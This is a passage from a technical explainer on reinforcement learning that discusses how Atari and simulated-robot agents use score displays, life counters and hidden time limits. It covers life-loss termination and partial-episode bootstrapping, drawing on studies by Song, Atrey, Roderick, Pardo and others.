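The simplest case has one number for each kind of feature. In the training level, f = g = x, and the correct output is also x. The policy computes w_f·f + w_g·g, and training minimises half the squared error, ½(w_f·x + w_g·x − x)². The gradient for w_f is x²(w_f + w_g − 1), and the gradient for w_g is the same. If both weights start at 0, they rise together until they sum to 1, at 0.5 each. The policy then makes no errors in training. In a new level where g = −x, the output is 0.5x − 0.5x = 0, although the correct output is still x.

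Any pair of weights that adds up to 1 gives zero error in training, so the training data don't favour 1 and 0, which would work everywhere, over 0.5 and 0.5. Gradient descent stops at the first such pair it reaches. It never changes the difference between the two weights, because f and g are always equal in training, so more training on the same level doesn't help. Song and colleagues proved that gradient descent also can't remove the part of the policy that relies on g in a simple control problem with a single decision and vectors in place of single numbers.

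A more prominent feature supplies a larger share of the policy's output. If g = 3x in training, gradient descent from zero ends at w_f = 0.1 and w_g = 0.3, so g supplies nine-tenths of the output. In a level where g = −3x, the policy outputs −0.8x, which is worse than outputting zero. Bright digits in a fixed place are a prominent feature for a network, which may be part of why policies pick them up. Song and colleagues found a similar effect when they added more features like g, with the gap between training and test cost growing roughly with the square root of their number.

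Varied training levels should solve the problem, but 47 Sonic levels were not enough. With one training level where g = x and another where g = −x, the only weights that fit both are 1 and 0. In Sonic, a likely reason for the failure is that the policy can combine the timer with the scenery. It can learn to jump at 0:12 under one kind of sky and keep running at 0:12 under another, which amounts to a separate list of actions for each level.

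Such lists of moves would be harmful on the test levels Nichol and colleagues chose. Sonic's levels are grouped into zones, and levels in the same zone usually share textures and objects but not layout. The researchers picked zones with more than one level and moved one level from each to the test set. A policy that recognises a familiar zone's scenery and then acts by the clock will play the moves for the wrong level, whereas on entirely new scenery it might have fallen back on general habits.

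Some networks memorise less readily than others. In one experiment, Song and colleagues showed the policy only g, as images, which left it no general rule to learn, so it could succeed only by memorising. NatureCNN could memorise 30 levels but not 50, IMPALA two but not five, and an enlarged IMPALA not even two. In Sonic, however, IMPALA gained at least as much as NatureCNN from covering the scoreboard, so its resistance to memorising artificial images apparently did not stop it from using a real timer.

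### Changing the displayed score in Amidar

Atrey and colleagues changed the score shown to an agent trained to play Amidar, a game like Pac-Man in which the player has to travel along every passage of a maze without touching the enemies. The agent was trained for 40 million steps with A2C (advantage actor-critic), a method that learns a policy and a value estimate together. Its saliency maps nearly always highlighted the player's figure, as expected, but surprisingly, they often highlighted the score just as brightly.

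The researchers considered two explanations. The agent might have learned to associate a rising score with higher reward. Or, since Amidar is deterministic, it might have built a lookup table from scores to actions and used the score to find its way around the board. They tested both explanations by altering the score in four ways in ToyBox, a rebuilt version of several Atari games in which an experimenter can set any part of the game's state. For each alteration, they averaged 50 samples over the first 1,000 steps of an episode. The last column gives a correlation, explained below.

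| Alteration | What the agent saw | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Intermittent reset | The score went back to 0 every 5 to 20 steps | 0.274 |
| Random | The score jumped to a number from 1 to 200 every 5 to 20 steps | 0.142 |
| Fixed | One number from 0 to 200 stayed up for the whole game | 0.041 |
| Decreasing | The score started at 3,000 and fell by 1 to 20 at every step | 0.119 |

All four alterations changed the total reward over time, usually because the agent died earlier. Atrey and colleagues single out the resets and random jumps, which scrambled the order of the numbers, as the alterations that lowered performance.

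This pattern fits neither explanation well. If the agent used the score to look up each move, a frozen score should have been disastrous, because the agent would have looked up the same entry for the entire game. If the agent needed to see the score rise, the frozen and falling scores should have done the most damage. The score may instead bias the agent towards a certain behaviour, while the rest of the picture usually determines what it does. A constant wrong score would then add a constant bias, which the agent can tolerate, whereas a score that keeps jumping would switch it from one behaviour to another in the middle of a move. The falling score is also a rather messy test, because at any rate above 3 points a step it reaches zero before the 1,000 steps are over.

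The agent's play changed, but the saliency on the score hardly did. This can happen because saliency measures how strongly the digits affect the network's output, not which action they favour. Suppose a score of 50 adds 2 to the network's output for going left, and a score of 80 adds 2 to its output for going right. Masking the digits changes the output by 2 in either case, so the saliency is the same. But if the display shows 80 when it should show 50, the agent turns the wrong way.

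The correlations in the table support the same conclusion. Atrey and colleagues took the differences in reward and in saliency between the altered and original games at each step, then calculated the correlation between them. Even the highest correlation in the table, 0.274, means that one difference accounts for less than 8% of the variation in the other. Two other kinds of saliency map gave correlations between −0.10 and 0.29.

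The significance tests are less reliable. The paper's text describes the correlations as insignificant for all but one alteration, but according to the p-values in its appendix, only the correlation for the fixed score was insignificant. Either result would be weak evidence, because successive steps of one game are far from independent. Also, when the agent died early, the researchers carried its last reward forward and set the saliency to zero, which can by itself produce some correlation between the two differences.

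The experiment shows that the displayed score influences this agent's actions, because only the score was false while the maze and the enemies followed their normal rules. The score must affect the policy, not only the value estimate, because an A2C agent doesn't use its value estimate to choose actions once training is over.

The result does not show that the agent used the score to keep its place in a memorised route. Networks often perform badly on images unlike those they trained on, and a score that keeps dropping to zero produces such images. A good control would alter another patch of the screen, equally large and about as salient, just as erratically. If that hurt performance as much, the score would have no special role. The 50 samples also appear to come from a single trained agent, and another agent trained the same way might rely on the score more, or not at all.

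### How the two studies fit together

The Sonic experiments changed what the policy could see during training. They show that a policy can earn a high training reward from the scoreboard alone, and that covering the scoreboard with a black rectangle during training slightly raises the reward on new levels. Song and colleagues did not show a trained policy false digits, so the saliency maps and the gain from covering the scoreboard are only indirect evidence that the ordinary policies used it.

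The Amidar experiment falsified the displayed score only after training. It gives direct evidence that one policy depended on the display, but it included no agent trained without it, so it doesn't show whether the display helped the agent learn or whether a policy without it would have been any better. The experiment also tested the agent only on the game it was trained on. Relying on the score doesn't hurt an agent that plays only the normal version of Amidar, because the displayed score is always correct there.

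In Sonic, policies may plausibly use displays as an index into a memorised sequence and do worse on new levels as a result, because the layout changes and the timer doesn't. But no one has shown a single agent reading the digits, following a memorised sequence and failing elsewhere because of it. The size of the effect in Sonic is another reason for caution, and it suggests that covering the score will not by itself make a policy general. Covering the score is still easy and seems worthwhile in games where it carries no information the agent needs. Covering the clock would do harm where the time left is part of the task.

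### Agents of 2025 and 2026

Several recent experiments resemble these two, but none changes the score alone. Li, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025), in *Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning*, made a saliency map of an expert Pong agent and found that it followed the opponent's paddle and the scoreboard. This agent had a memory and a more modern network than the one in Amidar, and it played optimally, so strong agents can evidently attend to the score too. They then hid the left side and top of the screen, which removed the opponent and the score, and trained standard DQN agents on what was left. The DQN agents failed to learn an effective policy, whether they played the game themselves or learned from recordings of the expert.

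The standard agents probably did poorly because the opponent was masked, not because the score was. The expert chooses its shots according to where the opponent is, so recordings that hide the opponent are misleading. For example, a shot to the centre looks excellent because the expert plays it only when the opponent is stuck in a corner. Li and colleagues also trained an agent to do well in the worst case consistent with the recordings. It did better than the standard agents on the same masked screen, and its saliency map centred on the ball and its own paddle. So an agent can learn to play Pong to some extent without the score, but how much the expert relied on the score remains unknown.

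Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention*, tried a much broader mask, which blacks out everything except the objects that a detector finds. PPO agents trained this way did as well as agents that saw the full screen, or better. In Ms. Pac-Man, the average score rose from 3,174 to 5,880. In Pong, both kinds of agent beat the normal opponent 21 to 0. When the opponent stopped moving while the ball came towards the agent, the full-screen agent lost by about 4 points on average, while the agent with object masks still won by 20. The mask therefore weakened at least one known shortcut, but because it removes all kinds of scenery, the result can't be attributed to hiding the score or any other single feature. The mask also gave little protection when the rules of a game changed, as when the cars in Freeway behaved differently.

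The Amidar experiment would now be easy to repeat on a larger scale. *JAXtari* (Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues, 2026) rewrote more than 45 Atari games to run on graphics processors, and PPO can train on 100 million steps in under an hour. The researchers trained PPO agents on 15 of these games and tested them on altered versions, where the agents again mostly did worse. The score is an ordinary variable in the game's state, so a few lines of code can change it after every step or change how the game draws it. One could train several agents per game, with and without sticky actions and with and without a visible score, and then show each of them false digits. Altering only the drawn digits would be safer than altering the score variable, because changing the variable would also produce false rewards in any game that computes its reward from changes in the score.

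## Life counters and lost lives treated as episode endings

Most players need to know how many lives they have left to play well, but they don't need the score. A life counter therefore can't be dismissed as a leak the way a score display often can. Lives also affect many Atari agents through their training code, which treats each lost life as the end of an episode, whether or not the screen shows a counter.

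### The count on the screen and the count in the emulator

The game draws the life counter over the scene as a digit or a row of icons, so it is part of the observation unless researchers crop or mask it. The emulator also reports a life count, which the training code can read directly. Stable-Baselines3, a library of reinforcement learning algorithms, reads this count after every step and marks the step as terminal if the count has fallen but is still above zero. It then stores the new count, so it also tracks bonus lives. When the count reaches zero, the code waits for the ordinary game-over signal, because in Q*bert the count can be zero before the game has ended.

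The emulator's life count affects only the learning target and isn't an input to the agent, so removing both signals requires masking the on-screen counter and switching off life-loss termination separately. The count also isn't always easy to get. *Implementing the Deep Q-Network* (Roderick, MacGlashan and Tellex, 2017) describes having to modify the interface between the program and the emulator because it passed on the screen, the reward and the end of the game but not the number of lives.

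### The counter as state and as signal

The number of lives left is part of the game's state because it affects how much reward is still to come. Suppose a game gives 1 point per step and every life lasts 100 steps. With γ = 0.99, the value at the start of the last life is 63. With two more lives left it is 95, although the two screens may differ only in the counter. If each life lasted 1,000 steps, both values would be close to 100, because rewards more than 1,000 steps away contribute almost nothing after discounting.

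A drop in the life counter also signals that something bad has just happened, and four stacked frames show it just as they show a change in score. This is useful to a reward model, which is presumably one reason Brown and colleagues masked the lives along with the score. It is less useful to a policy, because the counter drops too late for the policy to avoid that death.

### How a zero teaches fear of death

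The full version of DQN, published by Mnih and colleagues in 2015, treated a lost life as the end of an episode during training, but evaluation episodes lasted for the whole game. The Farama Foundation's *Environment Specifications* explains that at a real game over, the emulator stops until it receives a reset command. After a lost life, the game continues and only the target for that step changes, from r + γV(s′) to r.

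When a lost life ends the episode, the value of everything after it is set to 0. Most Atari games give no negative rewards, so this zero lowers the estimate for the action that led to the death. Bootstrapping then passes the low estimate back to earlier situations, such as a shark closing in on the submarine, and the agent learns to avoid them even though the reward never includes a penalty. *Observe and Look Further* (Pohlen, Piot and colleagues, 2018) says that life-loss termination makes an agent risk averse because an action that ends the episode has a value of 0.

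A numerical example shows how this can change the agent's choice. Suppose γ = 0.99, the current life is worth 40, and play after a lost life is worth 30. A safe move gains nothing now and keeps the life. A risky move gains 5 points but loses the life 20% of the time. For simplicity, the example uses the same values under both rules and does not reduce rewards to their sign.

| Rule in training | Safe move | Risky move | Better move |
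|---|---|---|---|
| Life-loss termination | 0.99 × 40 = 39.6 | 5 + 0.8 × 0.99 × 40 = 36.68 | Safe |
| Game over as the only ending | 0.99 × 40 = 39.6 | 5 + 0.8 × 0.99 × 40 + 0.2 × 0.99 × 30 = 42.62 | Risky |

If only game over ends the episode, a death lowers the expected return by 0.99 × (40 − 30) = 9.9. If losing a life also ends it, a death lowers the expected return by 39.6, four times as much. An agent trained under the first rule should take the 5 points whenever the risk of dying is below about 50%, and an agent trained under the second only when it is below about 13%. Roderick and colleagues write that an agent learns from life-loss termination to avoid losing a life "at all costs". This is slightly exaggerated, because even in this example the agent should accept a certain death for 40 points.

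Holding the values fixed exaggerates the contrast compared with a real game. If game over is the only ending, the value of staying alive should include both the current life and later ones. If the current life would otherwise last another 100 steps, the later lives add 0.99¹⁰⁰ × 30, or about 11, which makes staying alive worth 51. The risky move is still better, but only by 51.3 to 50.5. If the current life would last only another 50 steps, the later lives add 18, and the safe move is better by 57.6 to 57.0 even without life-loss termination. Whether the rule changes the agent's behaviour therefore depends on the game.

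On the last life the two rules agree, because losing it ends the game. In the simplified example, an agent trained with game over as the only ending should take the risk when it has lives in reserve and refuse it on the last life, but it needs the counter to tell these cases apart. Suppose a mask hides the counter and the agent is on its last life in a third of cases. The average value of play after a death is then 20, which makes the risky move worth 40.64. Because of this state aliasing, the agent takes the risk every time, including on its last life. Life-loss termination avoids the problem because the target covers only the current life, so the number of lives left no longer affects the value. It therefore works well with a masked counter, although it makes the agent too cautious whenever it has lives to spare.

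The incentive to avoid death also depends on the remaining play having a positive expected value. If an agent expects to lose points by continuing, the value of zero assigned at death is an improvement, and the agent has an incentive to die quickly.

### Training with and without the signal

Roderick and colleagues studied life-loss termination while trying to reproduce the original DQN results. The DQN paper mentioned the rule only briefly, but they found it was essential for matching the published performance. They compared learning curves for agents trained with and without it, testing every 250,000 steps. In Breakout, the agent trained with the rule improved much faster. The agent trained without it reached a similar score about halfway through training, though its results varied much more. In Seaquest, which has more moving objects and longer episodes, the agent trained with the rule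 was clearly better throughout.

There are two good reasons why the rule might speed up learning. In the example above, it makes the drop in value from losing a life four times as large, so the difference between a safe and a dangerous position should stand out sooner from the errors in the network's estimates. It also replaces V(s′), an estimate that may be badly wrong early in training, with a fixed zero, and it does so at all five deaths in a five-life game instead of only at game over. The documentation in Stable-Baselines3's *Atari Wrappers* similarly says that the rule helps value estimation.

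The comparison by Roderick and colleagues covers only two games, and the paper doesn't mention repeated runs, which matter because DQN's performance can swing widely within a single run. According to the same paper, an agent may average more than 400 points in Breakout and then, after more training, only about 200. The faster start in Breakout and the lasting gap in Seaquest are probably too consistent to be noise, but the size of the benefit is uncertain.

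Castro, Moitra and colleagues (2018), in *Dopamine*, repeated the comparison with five runs per setting. Dopamine is Google's software for training DQN and related agents, and it has an option to end an episode when a life is lost. They found that turning this option on improved performance in some of the simpler games. The choice could change an agent's score dramatically, but it affected DQN less than the newer agents they tested, C51 and Rainbow.

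This fits rather poorly with the claim that the rule is essential for DQN. The two groups used different training settings, and Dopamine's defaults include sticky actions, so the results don't directly contradict each other. Together they suggest that life-loss termination often helps, especially early in training, but by how much depends on the game and the rest of the set-up.

### When losing a life is worth it

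Losing a life can be the best policy, though Roderick and colleagues found it hard to imagine a situation where it would be. *First return, then explore* (2020) presents Go-Explore, a method that has the agent return to promising places it has already reached before exploring further. The paper tests it on Montezuma's Revenge, a game in which the player explores a network of dangerous rooms and rewards are rare. One version of the agent learned to sacrifice lives, either to get past a hazard or to get back to a room's entrance more quickly. This was a sensible shortcut because losing a life did not lower its score.

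The shortcut then ran into a bug in the emulated version of the game, which prevents a player on the last life from moving on to the next level. The agent often reached the treasure room at the end of a level with no lives to spare and got stuck. The life count is therefore real state, since it determines whether the agent can advance. For this version of the agent, the researchers then ended the episode at the first death. That goes further than life-loss termination, where the agent continues into its next life.

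Ending the episode at each lost life would hide such a shortcut from the learner, because the learning target would exclude any reward earned after the death. *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (2016) had already reported signs that this practice does harm in the same game, Montezuma's Revenge. The experiment used A3C+, an actor-critic agent that earns a bonus for reaching unfamiliar screens. The table gives the agent's average score after 200 million frames.

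| Version of the game | With life-loss termination | Game over as the only ending |
|---|---|---|
| With sticky actions | 142.50 | 1,127.05 |
| Deterministic | 273.70 | 273.70 |

With sticky actions, the agent scored almost eight times as much without the life-loss termination rule. Its best score was 3,600 without the rule and 500 with it. The deterministic row is probably unreliable, because two separate training experiments are very unlikely to give the same average to two decimal places. One figure may be a copying error. The paper calls the finding anecdotal and says that the rule helps achieve high scores in some other games.

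The paper's explanation is that losing a life in Montezuma's Revenge, and in most games, is very different from starting a new episode. Castro and colleagues describe the same problem, saying that the agent can't learn the true consequences of losing a life. The exploration bonus may make this worse, because there is nearly always more bonus to collect and life-loss termination treats every death as the loss of all of it. An agent that has to try dangerous jumps to find the next room could easily learn to avoid them. This would explain why a rule that works well in Seaquest does harm here, but the paper doesn't test it.

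Roderick and colleagues also object that ending an episode at each lost life makes the process non-Markovian, because the distribution of starting states then depends on the current policy. In Breakout, broken bricks stay broken when the agent drops the ball, so an agent that played well starts its next life with fewer bricks left than one that played badly. Strictly speaking, the game's transitions still satisfy the Markov property, but the usual assumption that every episode starts from the same distribution of states, whatever the agent does, no longer holds. Ending the episode at a lost life also makes the learner ignore the state it leaves for its next life. For example, it has no reason to prefer dying after it has opened a tunnel through the wall over dying just before.

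Pohlen and colleagues dropped the rule for a more practical reason. They trained agents partly on recordings of an expert who had been allowed to play on after losing a life, so they ended training episodes only at game over or after 50,000 steps. They also used γ = 0.999 instead of 0.99, which makes ignoring later lives a bigger mistake. A life that begins 100 steps from now keeps about 90% of its value at γ = 0.999 but only 37% at 0.99.

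Their method was the first deep reinforcement learning algorithm to complete the first level of Montezuma's Revenge. The agents also had expert demonstrations, and performance on games with rare rewards fell sharply when the researchers removed the demonstrations, so the result is not evidence that the life rule mattered.

### Recommendations and current defaults

The 2018 journal version of *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* recommended that researchers use only the game-over signal to end episodes. It acknowledged that this often makes it hard for agents to learn the significance of losing a life. But the benchmark is meant to test general learning with as little game-specific information as possible, and a life count read from the emulator is game-specific. The paper also considered the benefit of ending episodes when a life is lost questionable, given the result in Montezuma's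 Revenge. Roderick and colleagues favoured the practice but worried that methods that rely on such a strong signal would be hard to extend to robots or open-ended games that don't provide it.

The argument about information seems the stronger of the two, because life-loss termination always shows the learner which events count as failures, while its effect on scores varies from game to game. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018) notes that a reward of 1 per step alive is enough for a high score in Breakout, which shows how much an ending can reveal. However, an engineer who only wants an agent that plays Seaquest well has no reason to withhold useful information.

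Only some libraries follow the recommendation. Dopamine turns life-loss termination off by default, as does Gymnasium, which had more than a million downloads in April 2025, according to Towers and colleagues. The Farama Foundation's *Source code for gymnasium.wrappers.atari_preprocessing* includes a note that the 2018 paper advises against the option. In Stable-Baselines3, however, the standard Atari wrapper turns life-loss termination on and sticky actions off, the opposite of Dopamine's defaults. Agents trained on Breakout with different libraries' default settings may therefore be learning different tasks.

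EnvPool, which runs many games in parallel, leaves life-loss termination off by default but offers two versions of it. One ends the episode at each lost life. The other sets the discount to 0 for that step and lets the episode continue, which makes the target r + 0 × V(s′) = r. Both give the learner the same target, but the second keeps the record of the whole game intact. It also shows that life-loss termination is a choice about the value target and doesn't require the environment to report a false ending.

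Papers from 2026 still treat a lost life as the end of an episode. *Target-Aligned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists this rule among the standard modifications for its Atari experiments with double DQN, a refinement of DQN, and also starts each game with a random number of idle steps. *Endpoint Replay* (2026) also uses double DQN, but takes its hyperparameters from Dopamine and uses sticky actions instead of idle steps. Newer kinds of agent use the rule too. An example in the documentation for TorchWM, a library for world models, turns it on for training on Breakout.

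### Comparing scores across the two rules

A comparison within one paper is usually fair, because all the agents train under the same rule. Problems arise when researchers copy scores from earlier papers, often because rerunning the older methods would take a lot of compute. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* warned that researchers frequently ignored differences in rules like this one when they compared results. For example, Pohlen and colleagues reported that their best agent did at least as well as Rainbow in 36 of 42 games. Their agent's training episodes ended mainly at game over, while the published Rainbow agent's episodes, according to Castro and colleagues, ended whenever it lost a life. The agents also differed in many other ways, so it is impossible to tell how much of the gap came from the life rule.

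Changing the training settings can change which algorithm looks best. Castro and colleagues ran four agents on Seaquest, first with each agent's published settings and then with Dopamine's defaults. C51 led by a wide margin under the published settings, but IQN led under the defaults. In all the published settings, episodes ended when the agent lost a life and there were no sticky actions. The defaults reversed both. Several smaller settings also changed, so the new ranking can't be attributed to the treatment of lives alone.

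Because the libraries still use different rules, scores from 2025 and 2026 are no safer to compare than earlier ones unless the papers state which rule they used in training. Papers should also state the rule they used in evaluation. Stable-Baselines3 warns that, with life-loss termination on, resetting the game after a lost life only performs an idle step, and the same game continues. A researcher who writes an evaluation loop without knowing this could record each life as a separate game. In a game with five lives, the reported average would then be about a fifth of the true score.

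## Time limits the agent cannot see

A game usually shows when the agent loses a life, but it often doesn't show a step limit set by the training software, such as the five-minute cap on Atari games.

In a task that gives 1 point for every step a pole stays upright, a steady pole is worth 99.3 points with 500 steps left and 1 point with 1 step left (with γ = 0.99). The pole looks the same to the agent in both cases.

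Pardo and colleagues describe an environment like this as a stack of T copies of the same task. Each action moves the agent down one copy, and the episode ends at the bottom. The full state consists of the pole's position and the agent's place in the stack, but the agent observes only the pole. The observations therefore lack the Markov property. The next step may bring an ordinary frame or a reset, and the agent cannot predict which without knowing how many steps have passed since the last reset.

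### A chance of ending that depends on behaviour

To an agent that cannot see the time limit, the resets it causes appear random, with a probability that depends on the agent's behavior. If the agent spends a whole episode of T steps in its starting state, only the last of its T actions ends the episode, so it observes a 1/T chance of termination per action in that state. If it later learns to leave immediately and never return, that chance falls to zero, although the environment has not changed. The agent is therefore trying to learn a fixed value for each state from data that change as its behavior improves.

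The size of the effect is easy to estimate. If an ordinary step ends the episode with probability q, and the learner writes a zero into the target each time, the average target is

r + γ(1 − q)V(s′)

The hidden limit therefore works like a smaller discount factor. With γ = 0.99 and q = 1/200, the effective discount factor is 0.985, and the agent looks about 67 steps ahead instead of 100. With q = 1/3, it is 0.66, and the agent looks about three steps ahead. Since q differs between states and changes during training, no single γ would produce the same values.

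### Two kinds of limit, two value targets

The remedy, as explained earlier, depends on whether the limit is part of the task. (The token limits of language models raise the same question.) If it is, Pardo and colleagues give the value function the remaining time as a second argument, and the target after acting at step t is

- y = r, if the episode ends for any reason
- y = r + γV(s′, T − t − 1), otherwise

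The agent can now give the same picture a different value at each point in the episode, so the targets no longer conflict. Control theorists have long let value depend on the time. Pardo and colleagues credit a 1997 paper by Harada with first showing why the remaining time matters in reinforcement learning, but found that most later work and the popular benchmarks had overlooked it.

If the limit only serves training, for instance to put a walking robot in more varied situations, the target is

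- y = r, if the task itself ends the episode
- y = r + γV(s′), otherwise, including when time runs out

Pardo and colleagues call this partial-episode bootstrapping. The estimate at the cut-off replaces the rewards the agent had no chance to collect. In the pole task with γ = 0.99 and 50 steps left, the agent collects rewards worth 39.5. If the learner correctly estimates the value of an upright pole as 100, it adds 0.99⁵⁰ × 100, or 60.5, for a total of 100, the value of a pole that stays up forever.

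Some tasks need both remedies. If a task lasts 1,000 steps but researchers train on 50-step pieces, the agent needs to observe how many of the 1,000 steps remain. The learner should bootstrap when a piece ends before step 1,000, and set the value of future rewards to zero only at step 1,000.

### Two goals and three steps

Pardo and colleagues built the Two-Goal Gridworld to show the two remedies side by side. Entering the top-right cell earns 50 points and entering the bottom-left cell earns 20, and either one ends the episode. Each move costs 1 point, and staying put costs nothing. The agent starts in a random cell and has three steps. It learns by tabular Q-learning with a discount factor of γ = 0.99, keeping a separate estimate for each pair of cell and action.

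A cell next to the 50-point goal is worth 50 − 1 = 49 however much time is left, because one step is enough. Now take a cell two steps away. With two or three steps left, the best return is −1 + 0.99 × 49 = 47.51. With one step left, the agent can't reach the goal, so it should stay where it is and get 0. An agent without a clock sees the same cell in all three cases. It bootstraps from the next cell about two-thirds of the time and writes a zero the rest of the time, so its estimate settles at

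⅔(−1 + 0.99 × 49) − ⅓ = 31.34

This is wrong no matter how much time is left. The table extends the calculation to cells further from the 50-point goal, where the other goal is too far away to matter.

| Steps to the goal | Best return, 3 steps left | Best return, 2 steps left | Best return, 1 step left | Estimate without a clock | Estimate with bootstrapping at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
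| 1 | 49 | 49 | 49 | 49 | 49 |
| 2 | 47.51 | 47.51 | 0 | 31.34 | 47.51 |
| 3 | 46.03 | 0 | 0 | 19.68 | 46.03 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 11.99 | 44.57 |

In the last row, the goal is out of reach from the start, but the agent without a clock still gives the cell a value of about 12. So it moves towards the goal, loses about 3 points over three moves and gets no reward, while an agent with a clock stays where it is.

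The best policy for three-step episodes is to go to a goal if one is within three steps and otherwise stay. This rule depends only on position, because an agent that starts within three steps of a goal and walks straight there always has enough time. The agent fails to learn the rule because its training targets mix different amounts of time left. Pardo and colleagues note that Monte Carlo methods, which learn from the complete return of each episode instead of bootstrapping, don't pass value to out-of-reach cells in this way.

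The last column is correct if the three-step limit exists only for training. The agent in that column learns to head for the 50-point goal from everywhere. With these rewards, it should do so even from a cell beside the 20-point goal, as long as the 50-point goal is no more than 23 steps away. The standard agent in the fifth column doesn't learn this because it bootstraps too seldom to learn that the distant goal is better. It still bootstraps often enough to head for goals it has no time to reach.

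### Jumping at the last moment

Even with perfect training targets, an agent can't solve some tasks without a clock. In the Last Moment problem, also from Pardo and colleagues, the agent starts in state A, where it can stay for no reward or jump to state B for a reward of 1. State B has no exit and gives a reward of −1 at every further step. In an episode of T steps, an agent with a clock stays in A for T − 1 steps, jumps on the last one and earns a total reward of 1.

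The paper states that, for any T above 1, an agent without a clock can do no better than stay in A and earn 0. This is almost right. Suppose that the agent jumps with probability p at every step and that there is no discounting. If T = 2, jumping on the first step earns 1 − 1 = 0, and jumping on the second earns 1. The expected return is

p × 0 + (1 − p) × p × 1 = p(1 − p)

It is highest at p = 0.5, where the agent earns 0.25. Jumping at random therefore earns more than staying when T = 2, but much less than the 1 point the agent could earn with a clock.

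If T = 3, a jump on the first, second or third step earns −1, 0 or 1, and the expected return is

−p + p(1 − p)² = −p²(2 − p)

This is negative for any p above 0, so staying is best. The same holds for every longer limit, because with T steps the agent either jumps at once and earns 2 − T, which is negative for T above 2, or stays and faces the same problem with one fewer step. The paper's claim is correct from T = 3 onwards, but at T = 2 only for policies that don't randomise.

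Pardo and colleagues' third small problem is more like a real decision. A car sits in a slow queue, nine slots from its exit. Staying in the queue gives it a 50% chance of moving forward one slot, while overtaking raises that chance to 80% but carries a 10% risk of a crash that ends the episode. The car earns a reward only for reaching the exit.

With one slot to go and one step left, the driver should overtake, which succeeds 80% of the time, rather than wait, which succeeds 50% of the time. With two steps left, it is better to wait first and overtake only if the queue has not moved, which succeeds 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 90% of the time. Overtaking at once and trying again if nothing happens succeeds 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 88% of the time. The best action in the same slot therefore depends on the time left. PPO with a clock learned to adapt to the time left, while PPO without one settled on inferior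 mixtures of the two actions that varied with the random seed.

### PPO with and without the remaining time

The larger experiment covered 19 simulated control tasks in OpenAI Gym, in which the agent moves jointed bodies such as a walker or an arm. Pardo and colleagues trained one version of PPO on the usual observations and another with the remaining time added as a single number between −1 and 1, using the same 10 random seeds for both. The limit was 1,000 steps, except for Reacher, where it was 50, and both versions treated the cut-off as a termination.

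With γ = 0.99, the versions with and without a clock often performed about equally well at first, but the one without a clock later stopped improving, for example in Walker2d and Humanoid. Pardo and colleagues explain that better agents fall over less and so reach the time limit more often. The conflict in the targets therefore grows as the agent improves. With γ = 1, PPO without a clock often got drastically worse during training.

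In the pole task, the effect of a hidden time limit depends heavily on the discount factor. With 1 point per step and γ = 0.99, an upright pole is worth more than 90 whenever more than about 230 steps remain, which is over three-quarters of a 1,000-step episode, so a constant estimate is roughly right most of the time. With γ = 1, the value falls steadily from 1,000 to 1, and a constant estimate of 500 is off by 250 on average. When Pardo and colleagues plotted the learned estimates for a pole-balancing task, PPO with a clock had learned the correct decline, while PPO without one had learned a constant.

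A clock also changes how the agent behaves at the end of an episode. Hopper is a one-legged robot that has to hop forwards, and its episode ends if its body drops below 0.7 metres. With a limit of 300 steps, the robot with a clock learned to throw itself forwards just before time ran out. This gains some distance, and the episode ends before the fall can reduce its reward. Pardo and colleagues call this a "photo finish". The robot without a clock did not learn to dive, and with γ = 1 it learned to stand in place and collect the small bonus for staying upright.

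Pardo and colleagues report these results as learning curves with standard errors and don't give percentage gains. Ten seeds and 19 tasks make the general pattern fairly convincing. The curves don't separate the benefit of cleaner training from the reward gained from tricks such as the dive, but one dive can't add much to the reward from 1,000 steps of hopping.

### Learning to go on from short episodes

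A robot that dives at step 300 is useless for a task that requires it to keep moving. For such tasks, Pardo and colleagues removed the clock from the agent's input and bootstrapped at the time limit. Their Hopper trained on episodes of only 200 steps, about a second and a half of simulated time, and then kept hopping for at least a million steps, or about two hours.

Without bootstrapping, training gives the robot little incentive to stay balanced near the time limit, because a stable landing and the start of a fall both lead to a value of zero if the cut-off comes next. Bootstrapping gives the landing a high value and the fall a low one, provided the robot has met both situations earlier in other episodes.

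For their main comparison, Pardo and colleagues trained agents on Hopper and Walker2d in 300-step episodes and tested them for up to a million steps. PPO with bootstrapping did significantly better than standard PPO, including a standard version trained with the usual 1,000-step limit. However, the curves show the discounted return. With γ = 0.99 and a steady reward, everything after the first 500 steps contributes less than 1% of that return. The curves therefore mainly show how well the robot moves early in the run, and the single million-step run is better evidence that it can keep moving.

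The same team also designed Infinite Cube Pusher, a task with no natural end. The agent controls a ball and earns 1 point each time it pushes a cube to a target, which then moves to a new random place. Training episodes lasted 50 steps, usually enough to reach one target, and test episodes lasted 1,000. PPO with bootstrapping reached far more targets than standard PPO, which gives no credit for being well placed to reach the second target because training episodes usually end before the agent gets there.

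Bootstrapping works only if the value estimate at the cut-off is reliable. If every episode starts in the same place and lasts 50 steps, the agent may never see what comes after the cut-off, so its estimate there is a guess. Pardo and colleagues therefore recommend starting episodes from varied states.

Early in training, the learner may not have a usable estimate at all. Kernbach, Elsheikh and colleagues (2026), in *Actor-Critic Pretraining for Proximal Policy Optimization*, had another solution for this stage. They trained the value network in advance on complete returns from a policy that imitates an expert, and to get those returns they let the episodes run on past the normal limit T until step

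T + ln(τ(1 − γ)/r_max) / ln γ

Here r_max is the largest possible reward, and τ is the largest acceptable error from the missing later rewards. With γ = 0.99, rewards of at most 1 and a tolerance of 1 point, episodes need about 460 extra steps. Across 15 simulated robot tasks, the extension reduced the number of steps needed to reach the target performance by 10.4%. The method requires a simulator that can continue after the limit, and the extra steps add substantial computation when each step is demanding to simulate.

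Bootstrapping also makes the estimates more optimistic, which is sometimes a drawback. *Offline Policy Evaluation for Manipulation Policies via Discounted Liveness Formulation* (2026) evaluates robot policies from recorded attempts, many of which ran out of time. By default, a state in a timed-out attempt gets the value 1, the most pessimistic one. With bootstrapping, the value drops below 1 if the state leads to another that also occurs in a successful attempt. The method consistently scored best on the paper's measure for successes and worst on its measure for failures, and the paper attributes both results to bootstrapping. A robot that runs out of time may have been about to succeed or hopelessly stuck, and an estimate learned from other attempts doesn't always distinguish the two.

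### Old experience in a replay buffer

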